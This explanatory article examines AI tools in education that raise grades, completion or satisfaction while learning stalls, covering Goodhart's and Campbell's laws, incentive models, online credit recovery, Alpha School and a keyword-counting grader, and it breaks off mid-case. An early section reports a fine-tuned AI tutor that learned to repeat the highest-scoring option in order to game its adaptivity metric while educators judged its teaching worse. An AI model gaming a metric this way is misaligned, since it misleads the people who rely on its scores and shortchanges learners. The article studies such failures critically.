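# AI in education that serves the wrong goal: documented cases and the harm to learners

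## What it means for AI in education to pursue the wrong goal

Students use artificial intelligence for explanations, answers and drafts, and teachers and schools use it to plan lessons, assign practice, grade work and look for cheating. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 70% use AI tools for schoolwork, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Companies and schools often judge these tools by measures that are easy to count, such as homework scores, courses completed, minutes on a platform or satisfied users. Any of these measures can rise while students learn no more than before, or even less.

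For example, a student might have ten algebra problems due on Tuesday. She pastes them into a chatbot, copies out the solutions and hands in a perfect problem set. On Wednesday the teacher hands out the same ten problems on paper, with phones put away, and the student cannot solve them. The chatbot gave correct answers and the student met her deadline, but the teacher relies on the homework grade as a sign that a student can do algebra, and this student cannot.

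The grade in this example is a *proxy goal*, a measurable target that stands in for learning and can rise without it. The student's *assisted performance* is how well she did with the chatbot open. *Learning* is what she can do later without the AI, and Wednesday's sheet is an *unaided test*, one that students take without AI or other help. *Homework outsourcing* is having AI produce an assignment and so skipping the work the assignment was meant to prompt. It becomes *dependence* only if her reliance on AI leaves her less able or less willing to work without it, and one evening of copying can't show that. *Unaligned integration*, the broadest term, means putting an AI tool into teaching so that the tool, its maker, the school or the student pursues a proxy goal at the expense of learning.

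The word "later" in the definition of learning matters because even an unaided test can overstate what students will retain if they take it the same day as the lesson. The World Bank's *Is AI making us smarter or just making us look smart?* gives the example of a class that uses no AI and averages 90% on the day of the lesson, but 60% a week later without review.

An unaided test also works best when nobody taking it has a reason to cheat. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), comes close to this. Students do not study for it, according to the OECD, and the results do not affect their grades.

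Researchers and companies do not always distinguish learning from performance with AI help. When OpenAI launched *study mode*, ChatGPT's tutoring setting, in July 2025, its vice president of education told reporters that ChatGPT, when prompted to teach, "can significantly improve academic performance", according to Brian W. Stone of Boise State University. That could mean better homework or better exams without the chatbot, and only the second is learning. The same ambiguity appears in research, where only nine of the 51 ChatGPT studies discussed in *The Wrong Test* (2026) clearly barred the chatbot during the assessment. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) describes several studies in which students with general-purpose chatbots produced better work than their peers, then lost the advantage or fell behind in exams without the tool. It also finds that tools designed for teaching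 tend to produce lasting gains.

### Where a proxy can sit

A proxy goal can sit in the model's training, in the product's success measure, in the institution's target or in the student's own incentive.

*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) describes an example from training. The researchers built a metric of how well an AI tutor fits its teaching to the learner, on a scale from −1 to +1. The tutor plans five activities and makes five choices for each, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give. The metric scores each of the 25 choices separately and averages the scores. The researchers then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to correct the weakest plans. On those cases, the metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the ratings of 31 trained educators, who did not know which version they were reading, fell from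 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring option for each choice in all five activities, because this gives the best average. Such a plan treats the learner as someone who never progresses, and the educators noticed the repetition.

A product may use user satisfaction as a proxy for learning. A company that tunes its AI tutor to student ratings has a reason to remove whatever students find tiresome, including the parts that make them think. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025), a study of AI-generated programming hints, cautions that students' preferences often favor convenience over teaching value, and that optimizing for satisfaction alone may deprive students of the chance to struggle productively. The study does not show that a particular company has designed its product this way.

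Schools have their own targets, such as cost and staff time. Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements*, which summarizes evidence from the OECD's report, cites a 31% cut in the time that secondary science teachers in England spent planning lessons and resources. Saving teachers' time is a good aim, but it becomes a proxy goal when a school treats the hours saved as proof that the tool is good for pupils, because the figure doesn't measure what pupils learned.

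Students need grades. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of undergraduates at Dartmouth College and elsewhere in the United States, which found that many feel pressure to use AI on graded take-home work to keep up. A student may know that copying teaches her nothing, but if her classmates' grades are rising with AI and hers are not, she still has a reason to copy.

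So the fault need not lie in the model. In the algebra example, a more accurate chatbot would have changed nothing, and a less accurate one would only have lowered the grade. How students use a tool can matter as much as the tool itself. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with off-the-shelf AI and some without, then took unaided tests immediately and a week later. Students with access to AI scored higher on the first test and, by a smaller margin, on the second. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

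### The tools

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer questions and write text on almost any subject. One that supplies solutions on request is an *answer-giving chatbot*. A *guided tutor*, such as Khan Academy's well-known Khanmigo, is a chatbot that its makers or a teacher have set up to give hints and ask questions but withhold answers. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, attributes the success of the better tutoring systems to this approach, which leads students to find their own mistakes. But Common Sense Media found that 68% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general chatbots, while 14% use AI tutors.

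An experiment in high school math compared two AI tools, GPT Base and GPT Tutor. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students with the unrestricted GPT Base copied answers, including wrong ones, onto their practice sheets without fully understanding the material. GPT Tutor required students to attempt the problems. Sungu, one of the researchers, said that students tend to use standard tools as "an answer machine".

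Adaptive practice software, such as McGraw Hill's math program ALEKS, chooses a student's next problem based on her record of right and wrong answers. Such software is older than chatbots, and so are rule-based "intelligent tutoring systems," which follow scripted paths through a subject. Burns cites research reviews in which those older systems matched human tutors, so learning from a machine is not inherently harmful.

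Automated graders score or comment on students' work, usually essays and short answers. AI detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a passage, and schools use them to check whether students did their own homework.

### A test for each example

Three questions separate a real case of unaligned integration from a general worry about AI:

1. Is there an identifiable target, such as a grade, a completion rate or a satisfaction score?
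2. Did someone pursue that target, or did it rise?
3. Did learning, measured separately, fall or fail to rise?

A case counts as *documented* if the evidence shows all three, and as *plausible* if it shows the first two and someone has inferred the third. If an unaided test shows that learning rose, the case is evidence of benefit, regardless of what happened to the proxy.

The tutor that Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz fine-tuned is a plausible case. It had an explicit target, and its score on that target rose. Trained educators judged its teaching worse, which is good reason to expect students to learn less from it, but no students took a test after using either version. The English teachers' shorter planning time is a weaker case because it gives no particular reason to infer a loss for students.

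The third question is hard to answer because the student who failed on Wednesday might also have failed after doing her homework honestly. To show that the chatbot left her worse off, a researcher needs to know how she would have done without it. Nobody can observe that for one student, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups of students.

### Reading the numbers

Tests use different scales, so researchers usually report effects in *standard deviations* (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose students average 60 points on an exam with an SD of 15, so that roughly two thirds of them score between 45 and 75. A tutor that raises the average to 66 has an effect of 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4 SD, which is large in school research. It would move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 66% of it. Raising the average to 61.5 is an effect of 0.1 SD,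 which is small and would move the same student ahead of about 54%.

In a *randomized trial*, chance decides who gets the tool, so researchers can attribute later differences to the tool. For example, 200 students might draw lots, with 100 getting the tutor and 100 doing their homework as usual. If the tutor group averages 64 on an unaided test and the other group averages 60, the estimated effect is 4 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations. But one group may have more strong students by chance. With groups this size, even if the tutor had no effect, a gap of at least 4 points in either direction would appear about one time in 17. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data, which here runs from about zero to about 8 points.

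Those ranges matter most when a study finds "no effect". *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain in learning but no statistically significant change in student satisfaction or engagement. The estimate for satisfaction was −0.11 SD (interval −0.31 to 0.10). The estimate for engagement, measured by whatever each class had on record, such as attendance, homework completion or time online, was −0.07 SD (interval −0.35 to 0.20). Both intervals include zero, but the trial cannot rule out declines large enough to matter. It does show that learning can improve without a clear change in satisfaction or engagement, so a university that looked only at course evaluations and attendance would have found no reason to keep the tool.

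Random assignment supports only a comparison between the groups it created. If students in the AI group choose whether to ask for explanations or finished text, a later difference between those two kinds of user may come from how the students already differed rather than from what they asked for.

Researchers often cannot randomly assign students to use a chatbot, because students already have it. One alternative is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change among students who start using a tool with the change among those who do not. Suppose students who start using a chatbot average 70 on an unaided exam the year before and 71 the year after, while students who never use it go from 66 to 70. The chatbot users still score higher, but they gained 1 point while the others gained 4, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is −3 points. This estimate assumes that both groups would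 have improved equally without the chatbot. If the students who started using it were already losing interest in the subject, the estimate could wrongly attribute the effect of that loss of interest to the chatbot.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun, Matayoshi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between kinds of problem. It uses ALEKS records to compare word problems, which students can easily hand to a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are less susceptible to AI. After ChatGPT's release, college students' learning time on the word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. That decline could be good news if students were learning the same algebra in less time, so the study also uses placement assessments to see what students knew and whether being watched made a difference.

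## Why higher scores can come with less learning

Before chatbots, a student who scored well on her homework had usually understood the material, so her teacher could use the score to judge what she had learned. Two principles from the 1970s, one from monetary policy and one from the evaluation of social programs, help explain how such a measure can become unreliable.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

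Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found that the amount of money people held in Britain had a fairly stable relationship to incomes and interest rates. This suggested that the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates, and the Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending. Soon after the new policy began in 1971, the relationship broke down for the Bank's main measure of money. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the policy itself. Banks, now free to compete, offered such high interest on deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing what they borrowed.

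Goodhart turned the episode into what he calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes." The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

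A real statistical relationship can still break down. Steele (1999) points out in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that such a relationship may depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Homework scores and exam scores rose together because working through the problems raised both. A chatbot raises the homework score without that work, so there is no reason to expect the exam score to rise too.

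The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching but lost their value when the scores became the goal.

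Both laws apply to the student who copies her algebra. She misses the practice, and her teacher can no longer reliably tell from her work what she knows. But the laws are generalizations from cases, and Campbell described his own evidence as mostly anecdotal. They are a reason to distrust a target, but they can't be used to estimate how much harm to expect.

### When one task is measured and another is not

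Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when rewarding a measured result does harm. In their model, a "principal" sets the pay of an "agent," who divides effort among several tasks. In their main school example, the agent is a teacher who can work on basic skills, which a standardized test measures, or on higher-order thinking, which it does not. The school pays her a bonus based on test scores. She puts effort into basic skills until the extra pay is no longer worth the extra effort, so a larger bonus leads her to put more effort into them.

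The effect on higher-order thinking depends on whether the two tasks compete. If they are substitutes, so that effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, a larger bonus pulls the teacher away from the unmeasured task. If they are complements, so that working on one makes the other easier, the bonus helps both. The best bonus is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

for a given amount of random error in the test and a given pattern of costs. B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks. In the extreme case, where the teacher can move effort freely between the tasks and the school cannot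 do without the unmeasured one, the best bonus is zero and the school should pay a fixed salary. This result assumes that she will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay.

A student is in a similar position, with grades in place of pay. Before chatbots, her homework score and her learning nearly always rose and fell together, because the same work produced both. With a chatbot, her score no longer depends on her effort, so she can put less effort into both homework and learning, whereas the teacher moves effort from one task to another.

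### A grade that stays the same

Suppose, using invented figures, that a course grade is 40% homework and 60% exam. Without AI, a student spends 60 minutes on each assignment, averages 80 on homework and scores 75 on the exam. Her grade is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 75 = 77. With AI, she spends 15 minutes on each assignment, averages 95 on homework and scores 65 on the exam. Her grade is still 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 65 = 77. Anyone who looks only at the course grade will miss the 10-point drop in her exam score, which reflects what she can do without help.

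The result changes with the weight on homework:

| Homework's share of the grade | Grade without AI | Grade with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5 | 68 |
| 40% | 77 | 77 |
| 80% | 79 | 89 |

Using AI raises the student's homework score by 15 points and lowers her exam score by 10, so it raises her grade whenever homework counts for more than 40%. At 40%, her grade stays the same and she saves 45 minutes per assignment. At 10%, her grade falls by 7.5 points, which some students would accept to save that time.

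In the table, the student behaves the same way whatever the weights are, but a real student might do more of her own homework if the exam counted for 90%. The exam is also a proxy for learning, as the Texarkana contractors showed, so moving all the weight to it would make it the new target.

### Why the skipped effort matters

The example assumes that putting less work into homework leads to a lower exam score. Research on memory gives good reason to expect this, at least when the homework requires students to recall something or figure it out.

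In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students study prose passages and then either restudy them or write down everything they could remember, without feedback. Students who restudied remembered more when the final test came five minutes later, but those who had practiced recall remembered more when it came two days or one week later. Even so, restudying had made students more confident that they would remember. In one comparison, students who took three recall tests after a single study session remembered 61% of the passage a week later, against 40% for students who only studied, according to WashU's *Repeated test-taking better for retention than repeated studying, research shows*. The students who only studied had read the passage about 14 times, compared with 3.4 times for those who took the recall tests.

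Psychologists call this kind of recall *retrieval practice*. A student has to remember which step comes next when solving an equation, but not when copying a solution. But the experiments compared recalling a passage with rereading it, so we can't infer from them how much students would lose by copying algebra.

Retrieval is one of several *desirable difficulties*, conditions that make practice harder but improve long-term learning. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties into Practice and Instruction*, also list spacing out study sessions, mixing topics and varying the conditions of practice. Their theory distinguishes how easily someone can recall a fact now (*retrieval strength*) from how well they have learned it (*storage strength*). As Psychology in Action's *Desirable Difficulties in the Classroom* explains, easy practice can raise retrieval strength without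 raising storage strength much, so a student may do well at the end of a session and forget the material soon afterward.

Ease feels like learning because people judge what they know partly by how readily it comes to mind, and after a clear explanation, the material comes to mind readily. A student who follows every line of a chatbot's solution may think she could have written it. Rojas (2025) studied a university course in which students in the section with structured access to AI reported more confidence and engagement and gave the course better evaluations, but scored no higher on exams.

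Difficulty is only useful if the student knows enough to overcome it. Someone who doesn't know what a variable is will gain little from an hour alone with an equation, but a good hint might turn that hour into useful practice. So the argument for desirable difficulties also supports some kinds of help.

*Cognitive offloading* means handing part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator. It does no harm when only the result matters, but the purpose of homework is usually the effort. *Generative learning and generative AI*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes the worry that students are offloading the kind of effort that helps them learn. Rismanchian, one of the researchers behind the study of ALEKS records, used a stronger term, "cognitive surrender," when speaking to FutureEd. Rismanchian also conjectured that it might be happening in writing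 and science, though the study covered only math.

Students who offload work to AI could become dependent on it. They may never build the skills they hand over, or they may get so used to instant answers that they give up sooner when none is available.

### A model of help and delegation

Contractor and Reyes combine the benefits and harms in one model. A student has to write an essay and chooses how much effort to put into research, meaning reading and searching, and how much into writing. She learns from both:

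knowledge = a × research + b × writing

essay quality = writing + f × knowledge

Here a and b are how much she learns from each unit of effort, and f is how much of her knowledge shows in the essay. She values each unit of knowledge at k and each unit of essay quality at q. In a course, q would largely reflect the grade. Each additional unit of effort is harder for her than the last.

When she uses AI as a tutor, what she learns from each unit of research rises from a to a + t, so she does more research. When she uses it to write the essay, it supplies a text of fixed quality. Neither her own writing nor her understanding of the topic then affects the grade, so she puts less effort into both writing and research.

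For a student who uses AI only as a tutor, the net effect on learning is positive whenever t is above zero. For a student who also has AI write the essay, it is positive only if

k × [(a + t)² − a²] > q × [b + f × (a² + b²)]

The left side is what she gains from better tutoring now that only her interest in knowledge motivates her. The right side is what she used to learn because she wanted a good essay.

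Suppose a, b, f, k and q all equal 1, and the cost of effort is half its square. Without AI, the student ends up with 5 units of knowledge. If AI makes her research 50% more productive and she still writes the essay herself, she ends up with 7.5. If she uses the same AI as a tutor but also has it write the essay, she ends up with 3.25. To bring her back to 5, the AI would have to double what she learns from each unit of research. The units are arbitrary, so the example illustrates the model and does not estimate real effects.

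The model also shows why a school could once rely on grades to make uninterested students learn. A student who cared only about her grade still had to read and write to get it. If AI can write an acceptable essay, she has little reason to do either, even if the AI essay is worse than her own would be. In the example with the 50% boost, her own essay would have a quality of 10.5, but she would accept an AI essay of 7.4 to save the effort.

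One result of the model seems to conflict with the grade table. In the model, a higher reward for the essay makes delegation less attractive, because the student would write a better essay herself. In the table, her own homework score stays at 80 however much it counts. Whether a higher reward discourages delegation in a given class depends on how much students' own work improves when the stakes rise, and on how good the AI's work already is.

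Contractor and Reyes built the model partly to explain their own experiment, in which access to AI raised test scores on average, so that result is not independent evidence for the model. The model also leaves out anything the student learns in the time she saves.

### How evidence can separate the explanations

If AI tools harm learning by giving students answers, students' assisted work should improve while their scores on unaided tests fall. The losses should be largest among students who copy and on tasks that a chatbot can easily complete. A tool that withholds answers should do less harm. Changes in how students work should also be smaller when someone is watching.

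If tutoring helps, students should do better on unaided tests even when they spend no more time studying. The gain should still be there a week or a month later, and should be larger for students who ask for explanations than for those who ask for finished work. Students choose how they use a chatbot, so randomly assigning them to different versions of the same tool would be a stronger test of that last difference.

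A finding of no effect may mean that few students used the tool. Suppose it raises users' scores by 0.3 SD but only one student in five opens it. If the other four are unaffected, the average effect of giving the whole class access is 0.06 SD, which would be hard to detect in most trials. Researchers can check usage records to see whether this happened. If most students used the tool heavily and the average effect is still zero, either it made little difference or it helped some students and harmed others.

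AI could also displace other study. Time with a chatbot may replace reading a textbook or talking with classmates, and a student could learn less overall even if the chatbot taught her well. To detect this, researchers need to know how students spent the rest of their time. They cannot detect it with an experiment that gives everyone the same 35 minutes, as Contractor and Reyes's did.

A serious objection to the worry about offloading is that handing some work to a tool can free students to learn something else. A student who lets a calculator do long division has more time and attention for the algebra the lesson is about. Similarly, a chatbot that fixes the punctuation in her code might let her attempt a harder program.

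This leads to more learning only if the part she hands over is something she already knows or does not need, even as a foundation for the harder work. She must also spend some of the saved time learning, and learn more from it than she gave up. In the invented grade example, the 45 minutes she skipped on each assignment would have added 10 points to her exam score. If she spent that time on harder problems that taught her just as much per minute, she would learn as much overall as she would have without the AI. If she spent it watching television, she would be 10 points behind. An unaided test could distinguish the two cases if it covered both the harder problems and the skill she had handed to the AI.

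## Cases from schools, universities and learning products

Schools seldom give such a test when they adopt new software. Most of what people know about failures in products already in use comes from reporters, parents and a few research teams with access to a district's records. A case report can establish that a failure happened and often how, because a reporter can print the answer a student typed or the rule the software applied. It can't show how common the failure is. Families whose children are doing well have little reason to call a reporter, and companies choose which schools to feature in their own reports. Even if nine out of ten published cases were bad, most schools using the same product might be doing fine.

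### Completion: making up failed courses online

In American high schools, *credit recovery* lets students who failed a course earn the credit by taking it again. Darling-Aduana, Heinrich and colleagues (2024), in *Failing to Learn from Failure*, cite federal figures from before the pandemic showing that about 90% of high schools offered credit recovery, 15% of students took part, and 71% of the courses were online. In a typical online course, students watch recorded lessons and take short computer-scored tests. Most of this software is older than chatbots and far simpler, but schools have used it long enough for researchers to follow students past graduation.

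Slate's *The New Diploma Mills* (2017) traces the demand for these courses to pressure on school districts. Florida decided to count graduation data toward each school's letter grade from 2009. The state could replace the principal after consecutive failing grades, while an A or a large improvement brought extra money for things like teacher bonuses. A course that students can pass quickly raises the graduation rate even if they don't learn the subject.

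Milwaukee's public schools used courses from Edgenuity, a company that claimed 4 million students a year (Chalkbeat, 2019). In *A Look Inside Online Educational Settings in High School*, Heinrich, Darling-Aduana and colleagues (2019) matched 7 million online session records to individual student records. Taking courses online was associated with some gains in credits and grade point average, but mostly with lower math and reading scores. In a later eight-year study, *Does Online Course-Taking Increase High School Completion*, Heinrich and Darling-Aduana (2021) found that students who took online courses also graduated at higher rates.

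Researchers' classroom observations help to explain these results. Students pasted test questions into a search engine in more than half of 156 observations, and the district's settings let them retake the same test and find the right answers by elimination. Education Week (2019) reported that some students ignored the lectures and skipped to the final assessments. Heinrich told the paper that some teachers "said they didn't think that learning was happening." Vendors design many of these courses for teachers to do part of the teaching, but teachers often lacked the time.

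The lower test scores may have another explanation. Some educators told Chalkbeat that the courses kept students in school who might otherwise have dropped out, which alone can lower an average. In an invented example, 20 of 100 struggling students drop out without online courses, and the 80 who remain average 50 points on the year-end test. With online courses, all 100 stay, and the 20 who would have left average 35. The new average is (80 × 50 + 20 × 35) ÷ 100 = 47, three points lower, though nobody has learned less. Researchers can remove some of this distortion by using individual records to compare students with similar histories, but they can't remove all of it, because a student who is about to give up may have a similar record to one who isn't.

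Milwaukee is still a documented case because credits were an explicit target and they rose, while separate tests showed no matching rise in learning. The evidence that the online courses caused the lower scores is weaker.

The district and the company both defended the courses. Milwaukee Public Schools did not reply to Chalkbeat, but one of its documents cites an analysis in which students who took credit recovery were more likely to pass later courses in the same subject than students who had failed and did not take it. The comparison is sensible, though students who sign up to repeat a course may be more determined than those who don't. The district also says it worked with the researchers to improve how its schools used Edgenuity. A company spokesperson told Chalkbeat that online learning "empowers and benefits students."

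The company still measures success mostly by completion. It now belongs to Imagine Learning, whose research brief *Southern California Students Recover Credit with Imagine Edgenuity* (2026) reports average grades between 82.6% and 85.6% and a credit attainment rate of 100% in every subject. That rate could be the result of excellent teaching or of courses that nobody could fail. Another of its briefs, *Imagine Edgenuity Credit Recovery is Associated with Higher Graduation Rates* (2026), compares Texas schools that used the courses with schools that did not, accounting for their earlier graduation and dropout rates. This comparison is more careful, but it also measures completion, in this case graduation.

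A better defense of online credit recovery is that a diploma is worth having even if the student learned little algebra. Employers ask for diplomas, and someone who drops out may learn no algebra either. Heinrich and Cheng (2022), in *Does Online Credit Recovery in High School Support or Stymie Later Labor Market Success?*, followed students into work and compared those who had recovered credits online with those who had recovered them in ordinary classrooms. Darling-Aduana and colleagues summarize this study and others, reporting that online credit recovery had either no significant relationship or a negative one with later outcomes such as finishing college and earnings. Heinrich has gone further, citing "lower lifetime earnings" in a statement quoted by Government Technology, although most students who took these courses are still early in their working lives. A comparison with classroom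 credit recovery also can't show whether a diploma earned this way is better than none, which may be the choice for a student about to leave school.

### How a student can pass without the algebra

Darling-Aduana and colleagues examined the tests in a widely used online Algebra 1 course, copying all 1,408 questions. They do not name the vendor, which is one of the largest in the United States. A southern school district with about 10,000 high school students was using the course in spring 2023.

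Of those questions, 83% were multiple choice, and fewer than 10% asked students to do more than recall, understand or apply what they had been taught. A Google search turned up an answer to 90.5% of them, and 82% of the answers it found were correct. More than 70% had been online since 2020 or earlier. ChatGPT correctly answered only about a third of the questions when the researchers pasted them in, and another 22% after some back and forth. Today's models would do far better, but students could already find most of the answers on Google.

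Students could also pass by retaking the five-question "mastery test" at the end of each lesson, which they could do up to three times. The vendor's question banks held 10 or 20 questions per test, enough for at least one completely new version. But the classroom instructor checked 200 tests and found that two or three of the five questions came back on the retake in nearly two thirds of them, and four came back in more than 8%.

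A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a student needs four right answers out of five, every question has four choices, and she knows no algebra. If she guesses on a new test, she passes about 1.6% of the time. If three questions are repeated and she remembers their answers, she needs only one of the other two, and she has a 44% chance of guessing at least one correctly. Over three such retakes, her chance of passing at least once is about 82%.

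The course's second shortcut let students skip a lesson if they got at least 80% of its questions right on a pre-test. In the instructor's records, only 38% of these "mastery" scores were followed by a passing score on the same topic at the end of the unit.

On campus, an instructor unlocked the tests and watched students' screens. He also had students correct their mistakes and helped them with the math before a retake, so the repeated questions there may have done some good. At home, the mastery tests unlocked automatically and nobody watched the students.

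This case is plausible because the course rewarded students for passing and they could pass without learning, but the researchers did not give them a separate algebra test. The figures come from one course in one district, and Jeremy Noonan, the instructor who collected the retake data, co-wrote the paper. State rules offered little protection. As of fall 2023, 35% of states (counting the District of Columbia) had no policy on online learning or credit recovery, and only New York's policy on online credit recovery covered both the curriculum and the provider.

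*Online Credit Recovery* (American Institutes for Research, 2024) reports on a study of summer school students in Los Angeles who took either an online credit recovery course with a credentialed teacher in the room or an ordinary teacher-led course. The two groups did not differ significantly in credits earned over four years or in on-time graduation. The study doesn't show how online students would have done without the teacher. Its outcomes are credits and graduation, so it is better evidence about whether online courses make credits easier to get than about how much students learn.

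Some learning software has been linked to better scores on outside tests. *Evaluating a Personalized Online Learning Tool for Academic Recovery* (Darling-Aduana and Capers, 2026) examines i-Ready, a platform that tailors lessons to each student, in a southeastern district. Students scored higher on standardized math and reading tests when they used it, and the difference was larger for Black students, boys and students who qualified for free or reduced-price meals. This is evidence of benefit, though only an association, and one of the researchers has been among the main critics of online credit recovery.

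### Engagement: daily targets at Alpha School

Alpha School is a chain of private schools, founded in Austin in 2014, where children learn core subjects from software for about two hours a day. Adults called "guides" motivate them but generally do not teach academics. The children spend afternoons in workshops on skills such as public speaking. The chain planned to grow from about a dozen campuses to roughly 50 in the 2026 school year, with tuition of $45,000 to $75,000, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026).

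Alpha School bars chatbots from academic work to prevent copying. It says on its website that its software tracks students' focus and stops them from skimming or jumping ahead. The software also sets learning targets and records each child's progress daily. Students who miss their benchmarks may have to work longer than two hours, and those who do well can earn rewards such as a pajama day, money or help with a trip abroad.

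Some of the clearest complaints come from the campus in Brownsville, Texas, which opened in 2022. For the CNN report *What if I told you this school had no teachers?*, Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson reviewed messages and documents in which about half a dozen families raised concerns during the 2023–24 school year. At a 2023 town hall, several parents said the daily metrics seemed to matter more than learning. Some children stayed up late or put in extra hours on the apps to raise their numbers, and some ended up anxious or in tears. Jessica Lopez said her two daughters met their targets on paper but lost their curiosity, and that she discovered they had fallen behind when she moved them to public school in 2024.

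Another Brownsville parent, Jennifer Gabler, told CNN her three children had thrived. She said her youngest went "from zero to 100" in reading in four or five weeks and did extra work at home because she enjoyed it. Gabler also said changes to the apps had reduced stress, though she would like a teacher to step in when a child is stuck.

Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It told CNN that the early Brownsville program was a confusing mix of homeschooling and classroom attendance, that it was nothing like the school today, and that Alpha's apps and goals have changed.

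Brownsville is a plausible case because the daily targets were explicit and the Lopez girls reportedly met them. But the evidence that the girls learned less is their mother's account, and nobody has published their test scores. Gabler's children used the same software, so the targets may suit some children and harm others, or the families may have differed in other ways.

Alpha's main evidence that its model works comes from the Measures of Academic Progress (MAP), a standardized test used across the country. It is a better measure than the daily metrics because another organization wrote it. A report that Alpha gave CNN shows its students ahead of their peers nationally in 2024–25, and the company says they learn twice as fast. In Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, Andrew McEachin, who helped develop MAP, said such results may reflect who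 attends the school rather than what happens there. Most of Alpha's students come from families who can pay high tuition. Even at its school in Brownsville, one of the poorest districts in the country, half the students had a parent who worked at SpaceX, which has a launch site nearby, according to a 2024 promotional video.

Alpha has also used MAP scores as a target. Wexler's *The Alpha School Debate* describes a video in which a graduating senior recalls starting third grade at the 50th percentile in science. Her guide promised to buy her a cart of pink merchandise from Amazon if she reached the 90th, and eight weeks later she was at the 95th. She may well have learned a lot of science, but Campbell's warning about achievement tests applies here, since scores tied to prizes are a less reliable sign of what students know. Greg Kestin, who led a Harvard study of an AI tutor, told Scientific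 American that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge" that they can't apply elsewhere.

### Alpha's results on state tests

Alpha's software has also reached publicly funded schools, for which states publish test results. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with ProPublica, investigated Texas Preparatory School, an Austin charter school that adopted Alpha's two-hour program. In May 2025, an Alpha leader told state officials that most of the school's students had previously failed state exams and that 50% to 60% were now passing.

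The state's own figures were very different. The share of students who reached at least the lowest passing level rose from 19% to 21%, while the share at grade level fell from 10% to zero. The school received its third F rating in a row.

Without a similar school for comparison, the drop from 10% to zero doesn't show that Alpha's program made students worse off. The school was already at risk of closure when Alpha arrived because of low scores and failed financial audits, and the state decided to close it during the partnership. Students may have left, and those who stayed may have had a bad year for reasons unrelated to the software. This is still a plausible case of AI serving the wrong goal, because the school adopted a program with an explicit target of covering the core subjects in two hours a day, and the test results show no sign of the gains Alpha described.

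Arizona is the only state known to have approved an Alpha-affiliated charter school. Alpha predicted that 65% of the school's students would be proficient in English after a year and 60% in math, but preliminary state results put the figures at 28% and 10%. The forecast was badly wrong, but it's hard to judge the school's teaching from these results. The Texas Tribune gives no earlier scores for these students, and a school that attracts children who are already behind could teach them well and still have low proficiency rates.

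Alpha did not answer most of the reporters' questions, including those about its test scores. A spokesperson responded only to questions about earlier reporting by other outlets, which she called inaccurate and misleading.

These results had little effect on whether Alpha could receive public money. The Texas State Board of Education rejected Alpha's charter application in 2025, and one member said he was skeptical of the gains it claimed. Most of Alpha's private campuses in Texas then joined the state's new voucher program, which pays private school tuition for selected students. The office that runs the program checks that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for at least two years and gives an annual standardized test, but it doesn't consider students' scores.

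Better evidence may come from public schools. Scientific American reports that Alpha is starting to test versions of its model in two schools in Houston and one in Springfield, Massachusetts. If the districts keep records on similar students who don't use the software, researchers could compare the two groups, which has not been done in Austin.

### Speed and cost: a grader that counted keywords

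In September 2020, when many American schools were teaching online, Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50 out of 100 on his first junior high history assignment. The grade appeared within seconds. His mother, Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, realized that Edgenuity's software had graded his short answers and guessed that it was looking for keywords.

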